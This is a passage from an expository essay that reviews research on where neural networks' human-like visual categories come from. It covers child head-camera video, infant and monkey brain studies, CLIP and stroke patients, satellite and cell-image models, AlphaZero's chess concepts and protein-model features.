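Matching views across time is an alternative to designed augmentations, because the changes between views occur naturally. In three seconds, a dog may turn its head or walk into shade. But Schaumlöffel and colleagues also kept the usual changes of colour and position, so their experiment doesn't show the effect of matching across time alone.

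Matching views across time also tends to group things from the same setting, such as a knife and other kitchen objects. Schaumlöffel and colleagues compared the networks' similarities between objects with a measure of which objects appear together in photographs. For the vision transformer, the agreement was 0.41 when both views came from the same moment and about 0.48 when they came from nearby moments, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. People sometimes group things by setting too, but this differs from the grouping that puts dogs with wolves. The choice of which views to match can therefore affect which kind of human grouping a network resembles.

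### Video from a child's head, without words

Adults wearing cameras may be cooking or repairing bicycles, and they already recognise the things around them. Recordings from young children are closer to experience that nobody has organised for a network. The main collection, SAYCam, follows three children, known as S, A and Y, who wore a head camera for an hour or two a week from about six months of age to about two and a half years.

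Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020), in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, showed that self-supervised networks could learn useful high-level features from these recordings. Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, used newer methods and several comparison sets. They trained copies of one vision transformer with DINO's method on different collections, without sound or words, and tested each copy on nine tasks, such as naming objects, recognising places and outlining things. The table gives average scores as a percentage of the score for the same network trained on all of ImageNet.

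| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| All three children, 472 hours | 70% |
| Child S, 194 hours | 70% |
| Child A, 141 hours | 67% |
| Child Y, 137 hours | 65% |
| Adults' head cameras, 200 hours | 66% |
| Short YouTube clips, 200 hours | 75% |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 70% |
| Untrained network | 19% |

Broad groups also appeared without labels. When Orhan and Lake mapped ImageNet's categories as Caron and colleagues had, the network trained on child S's video placed dogs near other dogs and birds near other birds, and had clusters of reptiles, insects, vehicles, food and clothing. An untrained network showed little or none of this grouping. Given a picture of an elephant, the trained network sometimes retrieved dogs or primates, which are the wrong category but are also mammals. Given a thatched roof, it retrieved rolls of hay, which look similar but belong to a different category.

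The networks were worse than the one trained on ImageNet at separating objects from their surroundings. They responded more to backgrounds and contours, and had more trouble recognising an object against a new background. Poor framing may not be the reason, because networks trained on small parts of ImageNet had the same weakness, even though their pictures came from the same photographers as the full set. Orhan and Lake suggest that a network needs to see objects against many different backgrounds.

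Fine detail was another weakness. Orhan and Lake trained a separate model on child S's video to fill in the lower half of a picture from the upper half. It usually continued the colour, texture and rough outline correctly but couldn't draw convincing legs on a dog. The same kind of model did much better with ImageNet.

Training on a tenth of ImageNet, about 128,000 photographs, worked as well as training on nine million frames from the three children's recordings. Selection by photographers and dataset makers therefore seems to greatly reduce the amount of data a network needs. Comparing raw counts exaggerates this reduction, because frames a fifth of a second apart are often nearly identical. The recordings also cover only about 40 days of waking life, so networks trained on them might improve considerably with more video.

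People's choices remain even here. Parents decided when to record, and adults chose the toys, books and rooms in view. The training still used DINO's crops and colour changes. The map of broad groups used ImageNet's photographs, so the test pictures were well framed, unlike the training video.

### Adding the words the child heard

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, added speech to this kind of training. They used 61 hours of child S's recordings, with 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. Their model, CVCL, learned to match frames with what people were saying at the time, much as CLIP matches pictures with captions. The speech often doesn't match the frame well, because people talk about things that are out of view.

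In the test, the model received a word and picked the matching picture out of four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. It scored 61.6% on 22 things from the child's own surroundings, such as "car" and "crib". CLIP scored 66.7%, despite its far larger training set. A version of the model trained on frames randomly paired with utterances scored 26.7%.

The words generalised much less well to unfamiliar pictures. For 64 kinds of object shown on white backgrounds, CVCL scored 34.7% and CLIP 99.4%. CVCL was right more than half the time for only 16 of the 64. It also did poorly in the child's own surroundings with words such as "hand" and "toy", which refer to things that look very different across pictures.

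CVCL's design suggests that words don't create visual categories. The image network had already learned from the child's video without words when Vong and colleagues froze all but its final linear layer. Training on speech could therefore reweight existing features but not create new ones. A linear classifier fitted to the frozen network's embeddings with thousands of labelled frames reached 81.6% on the 22 familiar things, so the features needed to tell them apart were largely present before the training on speech. Words gave the model a way to find the categories, at least for things that look alike.

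If "car" was closer to "road" than to "ball" among the model's words, the same also tended to be true of its pictures, with a correlation of 0.37. But the model had been trained to match its words and pictures, so this correlation isn't independent evidence that pictures and words get the same structure from the world.

A single child's home might have been unusually easy to learn from. Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, therefore automatically transcribed about 500 hours of recordings from all three children and trained separate models on each child's recordings. The models for every child learned links between words and objects, and some of these links carried over to the other children's recordings and to different kinds of pictures. All three families spoke English and had a psychologist as the main carer, so their homes may still have been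 more alike than most.

### How much survives

Networks recognize everyday objects almost as well when nobody has curated their training pictures. When nobody has composed the pictures either, as in video from cameras worn by children, the average score falls by about 30%. Part of that loss comes from less varied data, and the networks still form broad groups such as birds and vehicles. The networks trained on children's video are better evidence for the world account than the original DINO, because they didn't learn from pictures that people had collected by noun. Photographers and curators seem to matter more for separating objects from backgrounds and for telling similar things apart.

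Augmentations are harder to dismiss as a source of human-likeness. Orhan and Lake also trained networks with MAE, which doesn't learn to match altered views. MAE did worst of the three methods they tried on the children's video, and it also did poorly in Takahashi and colleagues' test of broad groups. Choosing which differences a network should ignore may therefore matter more than framing the picture well, although MAE differs from DINO in other ways too.

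That decision need not be arbitrary. As Orhan and Lake point out, people see sharply only at the centre of their view, which is somewhat like cropping. A child who looks at a dog from several angles also gets different views of the same animal without anyone designing them. If a network trained only on matched moments from a child's video, with no artificial crops or colour changes, formed the same broad groups, the selection account would lose much of its remaining support. The head-camera studies measured accuracy at naming, maps of categories and links between words and pictures, but not agreement with human similarity judgements, so the test should include people's odd-one-out answers.

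## Evidence from brains, infants and animals

A network trained on video from a child's head camera shows what a learner could learn from such pictures, but not what the child learns from them. Studies of young infants and animals test the word account more directly, because their subjects make sense of the world with few words or none. These studies also bear on the selection account, because nobody frames what infants and animals ordinarily see or picks augmentations for them, although researchers do choose the pictures for the experiments.

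### The same 92 pictures for monkeys and people

*Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues, 2008) compared how two monkeys and four people responded to the same 92 pictures of isolated objects. The researchers recorded from 674 neurons in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex and scanned the corresponding region in people. A monkey's neuron has no exact counterpart in a human scan, so they used representational similarity analysis (RSA), with a table of 4,186 distances for each species, one for each pair of pictures.

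The same groups appeared in both species, although the analysis used no categories. Animate things separated from inanimate ones, and within the animate group, faces separated from bodies. Human and animal faces fell into one cluster, even though many of them look very different. For about two-thirds of the individual pictures, the distances to the other 91 were also significantly correlated between monkeys and people. The match was weakest for an aubergine and the back of a human head, the only two pictures that people had described as ambiguous.

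According to a summary of the study hosted by MRC CBU, a Cambridge research unit, these clusters did not appear in early visual cortex or in simple computational models of vision. They therefore don't follow directly from the pixels.

Monkeys have no words, so primates evidently don't need them to separate animals from objects or faces from bodies. This is strong evidence against the idea that broad categories come from words. It is weaker evidence that any good learner would form the same groups, because monkeys and people share ancestors and may have inherited a tendency to respond to faces and bodies. The groups also depend on the pictures used, which included many faces and bodies.

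People's deliberate judgements contain more than this shared structure. *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* (Mur, Meys and colleagues, 2013) found that people tend to judge two objects as similar if the objects produce similar activity in their inferior temporal cortex. But the judgements separated humans from other animals, and natural things from man-made ones, more sharply than activity in that region did. Words are more likely to have influenced these sharper divisions than the shared structure, although people could also learn the divisions by using tools or living among other people.

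### Categories before the first words

O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, scanned awake infants as they looked at pictures. The final data came from 101 two-month-olds, 44 nine-month-olds and 17 adults. The infants saw three pictures from each of 12 categories, including cats, birds, trees, towels and shopping trolleys. At two months, pictures from the same category already produced more similar responses in high-level ventral visual cortex than pictures from different categories.

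Broader divisions were also present, though weaker than in adults. The table shows the correlation between two of them and the pattern of responses in this region, after O'Doherty and colleagues controlled for the objects' size in the picture, elongation, colour and compactness.

| Division | Two months | Nine months | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animate and inanimate things | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
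| Large and small inanimate things | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

Two-month-olds have heard plenty of speech, but they can hardly know the names of squirrels and fences. The groups must therefore come from about two months of blurry visual experience, something present at birth, or both. O'Doherty and colleagues do not settle which. If the groups are present at birth because they evolved, the world could still have shaped them, over many generations instead of one lifetime. That would do less to explain why networks resemble people, because a network starts from random weights and must learn its groups from data.

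O'Doherty and colleagues chose the pictures that had produced the strongest and most distinct responses in adults. This somewhat favoured an adult-like result by making adult divisions easier to detect in infants, but it couldn't have created those divisions in their brains. One lateral area that responds to objects in adults showed no reliable categories in infants at two or nine months, although its signal quality was similar to that of early visual cortex.

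O'Doherty and colleagues also compared the infants with two copies of AlexNet, one trained with labels and one trained without them by a contrastive method. Both matched the infants in broadly similar ways, and the label-supervised network did better than an untrained one. Konkle and Alvarez found a similar near-tie between the two kinds of training in adults. The similarity between the two trained networks could mean that labels make little difference to the structure infants have, or that the test can't detect the difference, because 36 pictures from 12 distinct categories mostly test coarse structure.

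Infants' behaviour changes later than their brain responses. *Visual object categorization in infancy* (Spriet and colleagues, 2022) tracked where infants look, and CNRS, the French national research organisation, based its article *What lies behind a baby’s eyes* on the results. Finer categories emerge between 10 and 19 months, and the infants' groupings become more like those in the adult brain. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants’ brains* notes that what stands out visually affects where younger infants look, although they can tell faces from objects at some point between 4 and 10 months.

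Toddlers' handling of toys also suggests that broad groups come first. In experiments summarised in *Biological Motion Primes the Animate/Inanimate Distinction in Infancy*, researchers recorded the order in which children touched a mixed set of objects. At 18 months, the children separated animals from vehicles but not dogs from horses. By 30 months, they could make such finer distinctions.

Children learn many words over the same period, so the timing fits the idea that words produce finer category distinctions. But their eyesight, movement and experience also improve, and some of the progress comes before they can talk. *Acceleration of visual object categorization in the first year of life* reports that nine-month-olds' brain responses to categories at 12 cycles a second were equivalent to four-month-olds' responses at 4 cycles a second, so visual categorisation had become about three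 times as fast with little help from vocabulary.

### What a name adds for an infant

Words may still help infants form categories, even ones they could form without words. In experiments by Sandra Waxman and colleagues, three- and four-month-olds saw a series of pictures of one kind of thing, such as dinosaurs, while hearing either a spoken phrase or a sequence of tones. They then saw a new dinosaur beside a fish. Only the infants who had heard speech looked longer at one picture than the other, which suggests they had formed a category.

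At this age, lemur calls helped infants group the pictures as well as speech did, though the calls stopped working by six months. The early effect therefore can't depend on infants understanding that a shared name means the pictures belong together. It may come from sounds that make infants more attentive. The dinosaurs also looked alike already, so the experiment shows that speech can help an infant notice a resemblance but doesn't show that speech creates one.

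### Labels make networks less like mice

Mice provide a test further removed from human language and interests. Nayebi, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, used recordings from 1,731 neurons in mice that had looked at 118 natural scenes. They calculated encoding scores by fitting weights on half the scenes and testing them on the other half. The table compares networks trained on ImageNet's labels with networks trained on the same pictures by a contrastive method.

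| Network | Fit to mouse cortex, with names | Fit, without names | Accuracy on ImageNet's names, with names | Accuracy, without names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 37.3% | 41.3% | 36.2% | 16.1% |
| VGG16 | 33.2% | 37.8% | 58.3% | 25.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 37.7% | 39.5% | 63.6% | 38.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 37.7% | 39.1% | 65.2% | 40.1% |

The contrastive networks were much worse at naming pictures but fitted mouse cortex better. Removing labels did not always improve the fit, however. One design that Nayebi and colleagues built for the mouse scored 36.2% when trained with labels, 39.5% with the contrastive method SimCLR, and 35.6% when trained to tell how far a picture had been rotated.

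Earlier work in primates had found that label-supervised and contrastive learning did about equally well. Nayebi and colleagues suggest that mouse cortex serves many purposes at low resolution, while categorisation plays a larger part in primate vision. In line with this, a simulated rodent that had to navigate to rewards did better with the contrastive AlexNet as its visual system than with the label-supervised one.

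The result shows that a brain can develop a visual system for which human category names are a poor training signal. It doesn't show that mice group things as people do, because the fitted weights can hide differences in grouping and nobody measured the mice's categories. The difference between mice and primates is also a problem for a simple version of the world account, in which the world's structure leads every good learner to the same categories. If that were true, the same training should suit both, unless mice see too blurrily to pick up most of that structure.

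### Language and adult vision

Language could still influence people who have it. Russian has separate everyday words for two shades of blue. Xie and Alanwar report that Russian speakers tell these shades apart faster, and that the advantage disappears when they do a verbal task at the same time. This suggests the words help while speakers compare the shades, and haven't permanently changed how the colours look. Learning to read seems to have a more lasting effect, with changes that extend to the first visual area of the cortex.

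It is hard to tell whether such effects arise in vision itself or later, when people decide how to respond. In *Combined evidence from artificial neural networks and human brain-lesion models* (2025), Chen, Liu and colleagues tested whether language influences high-level visual cortex. They compared brain scans of participants from four datasets with three networks of the same basic design: MoCo, trained without words; a ResNet, trained on category names; and CLIP's image network, trained with captions.

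| Participants | Pictures | Task | Where CLIP added something | With matched training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 hearing adults | 95 objects | Name them aloud | Left side | Nowhere |
| 32 deaf adults | The same 95 | Name them in sign language | Left side | Nowhere |
| 33 hearing adults | 14 fruits and vegetables in grey | Judge whether each is normally red | Left side | Right side |
| 3 hearing adults | 720 THINGS objects | Watch for artificial pictures | Both sides | Both sides |

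"Added something" has a precise meaning here. The three networks group many objects in similar ways, so CLIP can match the brain partly through structure that the others share. Chen and colleagues therefore used a partial correlation, which removes that overlap. With only MoCo to remove, it would be

$$r_{CB\cdot M} = \frac{r_{CB} - r_{CM}\,r_{MB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{CM}^2)(1-r_{MB}^2)}}$$

where C, M and B are the tables of distances for CLIP, MoCo and the brain. If CLIP correlates at 0.30 with the brain, MoCo at 0.25, and the two networks at 0.50 with each other, CLIP's own contribution is about 0.21.

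CLIP contributed beyond both other networks in all four datasets. The ResNet contributed beyond MoCo in all but the fruit and vegetable dataset. The effect was about as large in deaf signers as in hearing speakers, so it doesn't seem to depend on spoken language or hearing. It was stronger on the left side of the brain, where most people's language areas are, in the three larger groups, but not in the three people who saw the THINGS objects.

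The original CLIP had also learned from far more pictures than the other two networks. To remove this advantage, Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with versions of CLIP and SimCLR trained on the same 15 million captioned pictures. The effect disappeared in both groups who had named the pictures (last column), where an influence of language should be easiest to find. The lean to the left disappeared everywhere. Earlier work with matched models, which they cite, also found that CLIP's advantage shrank and remained mainly in areas that respond to bodies and faces.

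Chen and colleagues point out that the smaller collection puts CLIP at a disadvantage. A CLIP trained on it correctly names 40.4% of ImageNet's pictures without further training, compared with 76.2% for OpenAI's version. That is a reasonable defence of CLIP as a model, but it means that the evidence from healthy brains for an effect of captions themselves is only patchy.

### Thirty-three stroke patients

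Patients with brain damage allow a different test. If CLIP fits visual cortex because language areas influence visual cortex, it should fit less well when the connection between the two is damaged. Chen and colleagues scanned 33 stroke patients whose ventral visual cortex was undamaged. The patients were right 90% of the time on the fruit and vegetable task, about as often as healthy people.

The researchers measured the condition of the fibres that link visual cortex with six language areas, using scans that track how water moves through tissue. Water moves mainly along the length of healthy fibres. For each set of fibres, the researchers fitted a regression relating its condition to how well the three networks matched the patient's visual cortex, controlling for the total amount of damage.

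The regression was significant for only one of the six connections, the one to the left angular gyrus, which combines meanings from language and the senses. In patients with more damage to these fibres, the visual cortex matched CLIP less well and MoCo better. The fibres' condition had a correlation of 0.41 with CLIP's own contribution and −0.51 with MoCo's. For the corresponding fibres to the right angular gyrus, which is less specialised for language, the correlations were −0.12 and 0.12, and neither was significant.

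This result held up better under matched training than the comparison of healthy brains did. When Chen and colleagues used versions of CLIP and SimCLR trained on the same pictures, CLIP's contribution still correlated at 0.34 with the condition of the fibres to the left angular gyrus. If CLIP's advantage came only from its larger collection of pictures, this correlation wouldn't appear.

The statistics are not strong, though. Chen and colleagues tested six connections without correcting for the number of tests. The usual correction would require a p-value below about 0.008, and theirs was 0.020. The matched result had a p-value of 0.028 in a test for a correlation in one direction only, so a test in both directions would put it just above the conventional limit of 0.05. With 33 people, the matched correlation of 0.18 for the right angular gyrus isn't clearly different from 0.34.

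CLIP's loss and MoCo's gain also depend on each other. In the earlier example, if damage raises MoCo's correlation with the brain from 0.25 to 0.35 and leaves CLIP's at 0.30, CLIP's own contribution falls from 0.21 to 0.15, even though CLIP fits the brain as well as before. The visual cortex could therefore have become more like MoCo, less like CLIP, or both.

Strokes don't damage connections at random, which limits what Chen and colleagues call a causal test. A stroke that harms these fibres may also harm neighbouring ones, and a measure of total damage can't fully account for where the damage is. The patients also saw only 14 objects, all fruits or vegetables, so the result can't show whether damage changes the division between animals and objects.

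If the finding holds up, it suggests language affects human vision differently from how captions affect CLIP. Captions shape CLIP's image network during training, and the trained network needs no text to embed a picture. In people, losing the connection between visual cortex and language areas in adulthood seems to change visual cortex, so language areas may influence it whenever someone looks at something. Alternatively, visual cortex may have reorganised in the months after the stroke. We would expect neither if childhood naming had left a fixed set of categories.

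### Text that predicts a monkey's brain

A network trained with words can fit brain activity better even if words didn't shape the brain. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which models trained only on text predicted activity in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex and human visual cortex about as well as vision models did. Language can't have shaped the monkeys' brains, so text must contain some of the structure that their visual systems pick up without language.

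This fits the Platonic argument that words and sights can share patterns of co-occurrence. Chen and colleagues give the example of a hammer and a hand, which are related in language and also in what people see and do. CLIP might likewise fit human visual cortex because captions emphasise relations that the cortex learned from sight and action. Consistent with this, Xie and Alanwar report that what people born blind learn from language about how animals look mostly agrees with what sighted people know, except for colour.

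This weakens any argument for the word account that relies only on how well a model fits the brain. The data from stroke patients are more informative, because a resemblance between text and the visible world does not explain why CLIP's fit would depend on a connection to a language area. But the human result has the statistical problems already described, and the monkey result may partly reflect the flexibility of the methods for predicting brain activity.

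### A mug in the shape of a cow

A cow-shaped mug looks like an animal, but people usually call it a mug. Adults' high-level visual cortex responds to such objects much as it does to animals. AlexNet didn't acquire this bias from training on ecoset's everyday categories. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* also tested whether other kinds of training would produce it. The table gives average distances between embeddings, scaled so that each network's average distance is 1.

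| Network | From animal-shaped objects to animals | To ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, trained on ImageNet's names | 1.18 | 0.77 |
| The same, tuned to separate animals from objects | 1.62 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, trained to rely on shape more than texture | 1.17 | 0.81 |
| CLIP | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| AlexNet, tuned to class animal-shaped objects as animals | 0.53 | 1.47 |

Training on names grouped the cow-shaped mug with other mugs, and extra training on the broad division between animals and objects moved it even further from cows. CLIP placed animal-shaped objects halfway between animals and objects, perhaps because captions often mention both. A program that writes captions from CLIP's embeddings mentioned an animal and an object for seven of nine pictures, and described the cow-shaped mug as a coffee cup with a cow on it. Only the network explicitly trained to class animal-shaped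 objects as animals shared the human bias toward grouping them with animals, and it also matched high-level visual cortex best.

Here the visual brain follows an object's appearance, or the idea of an animal, rather than its everyday name. This counts against the simplest account based on words, but it doesn't favour learning from pictures alone, because a contrastive AlexNet trained without labels also lacked the human bias. The researchers suggest that people acquire this bias from a lifetime with toys and ornaments that others treat as animals.

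Evidence from infants makes that explanation less certain. In O'Doherty and colleagues' scans, brain responses to rubber ducks grouped with responses to animals at two months, nine months and in adulthood. Two-month-olds don't know the word "duck" and have had little time to learn what toys stand for. The evidence is slight, since it comes from three pictures of one kind of toy, and the grouping might be due to simple features such as a rounded outline.

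Eyes may be an important part of the effect. In *Animacy cues facilitate 10-month-olds' categorization of novel objects with similar insides* (2018), Anderson, Meagher and colleagues gave 58 infants unfamiliar objects that looked different outside but had the same insides. The infants grouped the objects when they had eyes, but not when they had plastic spoons on top or nothing added. A shared mark was therefore not enough, and the infants seem to have treated eyes as a sign that the objects were alike in some deeper way. By contrast, a network that has to name a cow-shaped mug correctly learns to discount the eyes and horns, because they are misleading clues to the name.

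## Models trained on satellite images, cells, game play and molecules

Infants and monkeys see faces, animals and objects, much as human adults do. Satellites, microscopes and DNA sequencers record things that nobody sees with the naked eye, and a chess program can make its own training data by playing against itself. If models trained on such data still develop human-like structure, captions and photographers' choices can't easily explain it. But the evidence is hard to interpret because researchers have mostly tested these models with everyday photographs or human-made lists of concepts.

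### One network, three kinds of picture

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained three DINOv3 models from scratch. The models had the same design and differed only in their training images. Each had 300 million weights and learned from 10 million images. One learned from everyday pictures, sampled at random from the mostly Instagram photographs used to train the original DINOv3. Another learned from satellite images with a resolution of 60 centimetres per pixel. The third learned from fluorescence microscope images of cells, with structures such as the nucleus and the mitochondria in separate channels.

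They compared the networks with two sets of brain recordings. In the first, eight people each viewed 10,000 photographs of natural scenes in an fMRI scanner, which shows where the brain responds. In the second, four other people viewed 22,500 photographs of the THINGS objects during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the timing of brain responses.

Raugel and colleagues calculated an encoding score from both sets of recordings. They also tested whether the network and the brain process pictures in a similar order. For the spatial score, they found the layer that best predicted each brain region's activity, then correlated the layer's depth with the region's distance from the first visual area. The temporal score uses the timing of brain responses instead of distance, and is high if deeper layers best predict later responses.

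Training raised all three scores for all three kinds of picture. The copy trained on everyday pictures scored significantly higher than the others on all three, and it led in most brain regions. The full-size DINOv3, trained on 1.7 billion everyday pictures, had an average encoding score of 0.03 before training and 0.09 afterwards, with 0.45 at the best site.

According to Raugel and colleagues, the satellite and cell networks partly converged with the brain, in early visual areas. They suggest that simple statistics common to all these images are enough for brain-like features to start forming. This makes sense because a field and a table both have edges. Their suggestion also fits the full-size network's training, in which the match with early visual areas developed first and the match with prefrontal areas took far more data. Across regions, the time taken to reach half the final score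 correlated at 0.91 with distance from the first visual area.

The partial convergence supports the world account for edges and textures, since nobody framed the satellite or cell images to resemble everyday scenes. It is much weaker evidence about categories, because a network can have a high encoding score and still group things differently from people, and nobody compared these three networks' groupings with human ones.

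### The test pictures were everyday photographs

All the brain recordings came from people looking at everyday photographs, and only one of the three networks was trained on such photographs. A network trained on satellite images might organise rivers, forests and suburbs as a geographer would, but this test would not detect that. The network trained on everyday photographs may have matched the recordings best because its training made it more brain-like in general, or simply because the test pictures resembled its training images.

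Raugel and colleagues suggest that the everyday network did better because brains have also learned from everyday scenes and not from satellite or cell images. The network's lead in the first visual area makes this a plausible part of the explanation, because that area responds mostly to edges and local patterns, and learning about dogs and kitchens shouldn't help much there. Learning about objects and places could also have contributed, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

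Results on medical images show how much the choice of test pictures can matter. In *Beyond Natural-Image Foundation Models*, Budimir, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared a DINOv3 network trained on 493 million satellite images with one of the same design trained on 1.7 billion everyday pictures. They kept both networks fixed and fitted a small output layer to outline structures in pictures of the retina. The table gives Dice scores, which measure overlap with reference outlines, with 100 a perfect match. The last column shows the better of two networks that had also trained on retinal images.

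| What the network had to outline | Satellite training | Everyday training | Retinal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding, ultra-wide photographs | 42.5 | 37.3 | Not tested |
| Blood vessels, ultra-wide photographs | 47.9 | 46.4 | Not tested |
| Lesions and optic disc, standard photographs | 48.0 | 45.7 | 43.2 |
| Blood vessels, standard photographs | 60.5 | 60.6 | 57.0 |

Budimir and colleagues had expected training on satellite images to help because rivers and roads branch like blood vessels. The satellite network did better on three of these four tasks, despite learning from fewer than a third as many pictures. These scores don't measure how closely the networks match human similarity judgements, but they show that which network does better can depend on the kind of picture.

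A fairer version of the brain experiment would also show people satellite and cell images, then test how well each of the three networks predicts brain responses to all three kinds of picture. If the network trained on everyday images predicted responses best for every kind, everyday training would seem to produce more brain-like vision in general. If each network did best on the kind of picture it was trained on, familiarity would be the better explanation.

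A poor result for the satellite network wouldn't count against the world account. At 60 centimetres per pixel, a dog covers one or two pixels, so no learner could discover dogs from these images. The cell images also reflect human choices, because biologists pick fluorescent markers to show structures they have already named.

### Human chess concepts without human games

The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from random moves, and became stronger than any human player. For each position, its network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses these outputs to explore continuations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether the network had developed concepts that human players use.

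McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any rule that turns a chess position into a number. A simple example gives 1 if a player has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. More complex concepts measure king safety or piece mobility. Many came from the scoring function of Stockfish 8, a strong chess engine, and they wrote another 116 themselves.

For each concept, they fitted a "probe", a weighted sum that predicts the concept from the 16,384 numbers in one layer of the network. With z_n for the layer's numbers at position n and c_n for the concept's true value there, the probe for a continuous concept minimises

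$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(w\cdot z_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\sum_i |w_i| + |b|\right)$$

The second term penalises large weights and drives most of them to zero, so the probe has to rely on a small part of the layer. McGrath and colleagues fitted probes on up to 100,000 positions and tested them on others. They repeated this for every layer and many stages of training. An r² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average.

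A board position already determines all these concepts, so the network can't add information, but it can compute a concept in a form that can be recovered by a weighted sum. McGrath and colleagues therefore also fitted probes on the raw board, to see how much the network's computation had helped. As another control, they fitted probes to predict random numbers, to check that a probe couldn't succeed on arbitrary targets.

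Many concepts became much easier to read during training, and a second training run gave very similar results.

| Training steps | What developed |
|---|---|
| 0 | All 20 opening moves about equally likely |
| 16,000 | Material (the value of the pieces on the board) starts to predict the network's evaluation |
| 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility start to matter, and many probes begin to improve |
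| 25,000–60,000 | Standard openings appear |
| 64,000 | A probe at the tenth layer predicts Stockfish's overall score with an r² above 0.75 |
| 128,000 | The values of the pieces settle close to those that beginners learn |

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, noticed part of this sequence before seeing the other results, when he looked at random samples of games between versions from different stages. He found that the version at 16,000 steps had only a crude grasp of material, and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety.

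Probes failed for some concepts, especially ones involving pawns. The method may be at fault, since a probe limited to a few of the layer's numbers will do poorly on a concept spread over many squares. Threats and material were easiest to read from early layers and harder to read from later ones, so the network may use these concepts as intermediate steps.

McGrath and colleagues examined the 12 positions where the probe's score for White most exceeded Stockfish's. In all of them, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring function doesn't need to account for such captures because its search follows exchanges of pieces to the end, whereas AlphaZero's search may stop partway through one. The concepts a network needs can therefore depend on the search it is used with as well as on the game.

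### Where AlphaZero and human history part

AlphaZero reached many familiar ideas by an unfamiliar route. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of first moves by their entropy:

$$H = -\sum_m p_m \log_2 p_m$$

Here p_m is the share of games that begin with move m. Entropy is zero if every game begins the same way and 4.32 bits if all 20 first moves are equally common. In the 135 recorded games from before 1800, it was 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone began with the same good move, advancing the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the twentieth century it had risen to 1.87 bits as players gradually accepted other first moves. AlphaZero began by trying every first move, and its entropy fell from 4.32 bits to between 2.76 and 3.02 in three training runs as it discarded the bad ones.

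The runs also differed from each other. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black can reply with the Berlin defence, which brings out a knight, or with a small pawn move. Human players long thought the Berlin slightly worse, and it became popular among top players only after Kramnik took it up. Two of four AlphaZero runs gave the Berlin a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the pawn move nearly as much. The replies are about equally good, so the rules of chess don't determine which one a strong player will prefer. Similarly, the world might fix the categories that matter most to any learner but leave the choice between about equally useful ones to chance or custom.

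AlphaZero learned chess without human games, but people invented the pieces, the moves and the goal, and any strong player has to keep track of threats to the king. Its input also sorts the pieces by kind in advance, with a separate grid for the positions of each kind. The positions used to test the probes came from human games, so the results don't show how well the same concepts describe positions that only AlphaZero would reach.

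The result is therefore good evidence that a learner can develop human concepts without labels, captions or examples of human behaviour, as long as the concepts help with its task. It is weaker evidence about categories such as "dog" and "cup", because nature has no set rules for which differences count.

### Features in proteins and genomes

Proteins are a better test in this respect because people didn't invent them. A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually written as a string of letters. ESM-2 is a language model trained on such strings, without descriptions of what the proteins do. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) looked for biological concepts inside a small version of ESM-2 with six layers of 320 units each.

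Single units are hard to interpret because each may respond to several unrelated things. Simon and Zou therefore trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's state as a sum of a few "features" from a much longer list:

$$x \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{10{,}240} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here x is the layer's 320 numbers for one amino acid, d_i is the direction for feature i, and f_i(x) is how active that feature is. Training pushes most activities to zero, so each amino acid activates only a few features.

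They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a protein database that experts have annotated. The concepts include binding sites and recurring stretches of sequence called domains. A feature counted as a match if its F1 score was above 0.5, where

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of a feature's activations that fall inside the concept, and recall is the share of the concept that the feature covers. The F1 score can depend heavily on how researchers count recall. One feature responded to just two amino acids in a domain that is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision was perfect, but it covered only 1.1% of the domain's amino acids, so its F1 was about 0.02. Simon and Zou instead counted a domain as found if the feature was active anywhere inside it. The feature was active in all 45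 examples, so its F1 by this count was 1.

| What they compared with Swiss-Prot | Matches in the best layer | Different concepts matched |
|---|---|---|
| Single units | 46 | 15 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2,548 | 143 |
| Features from a network with shuffled weights | 0 | 0 |

With 10,240 features and 433 concepts, there are over 4 million possible pairs in each layer, so some would match by luck. Simon and Zou therefore required each match to hold up on proteins they had set aside. The shuffled network provides another control. It still produced hundreds of features for individual amino acids, which are visible in the input, but none for the biological concepts, so ESM-2 must have acquired its features for those concepts through training.

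About two-thirds of the Swiss-Prot concepts matched no feature, and fewer than 20% of the features matched a Swiss-Prot label. Some of the other features may correspond to real biology that Swiss-Prot doesn't label. One feature responded strongly to a protein that Swiss-Prot had not labeled as having a pattern called a Nudix box, and another database confirmed that the protein has one.

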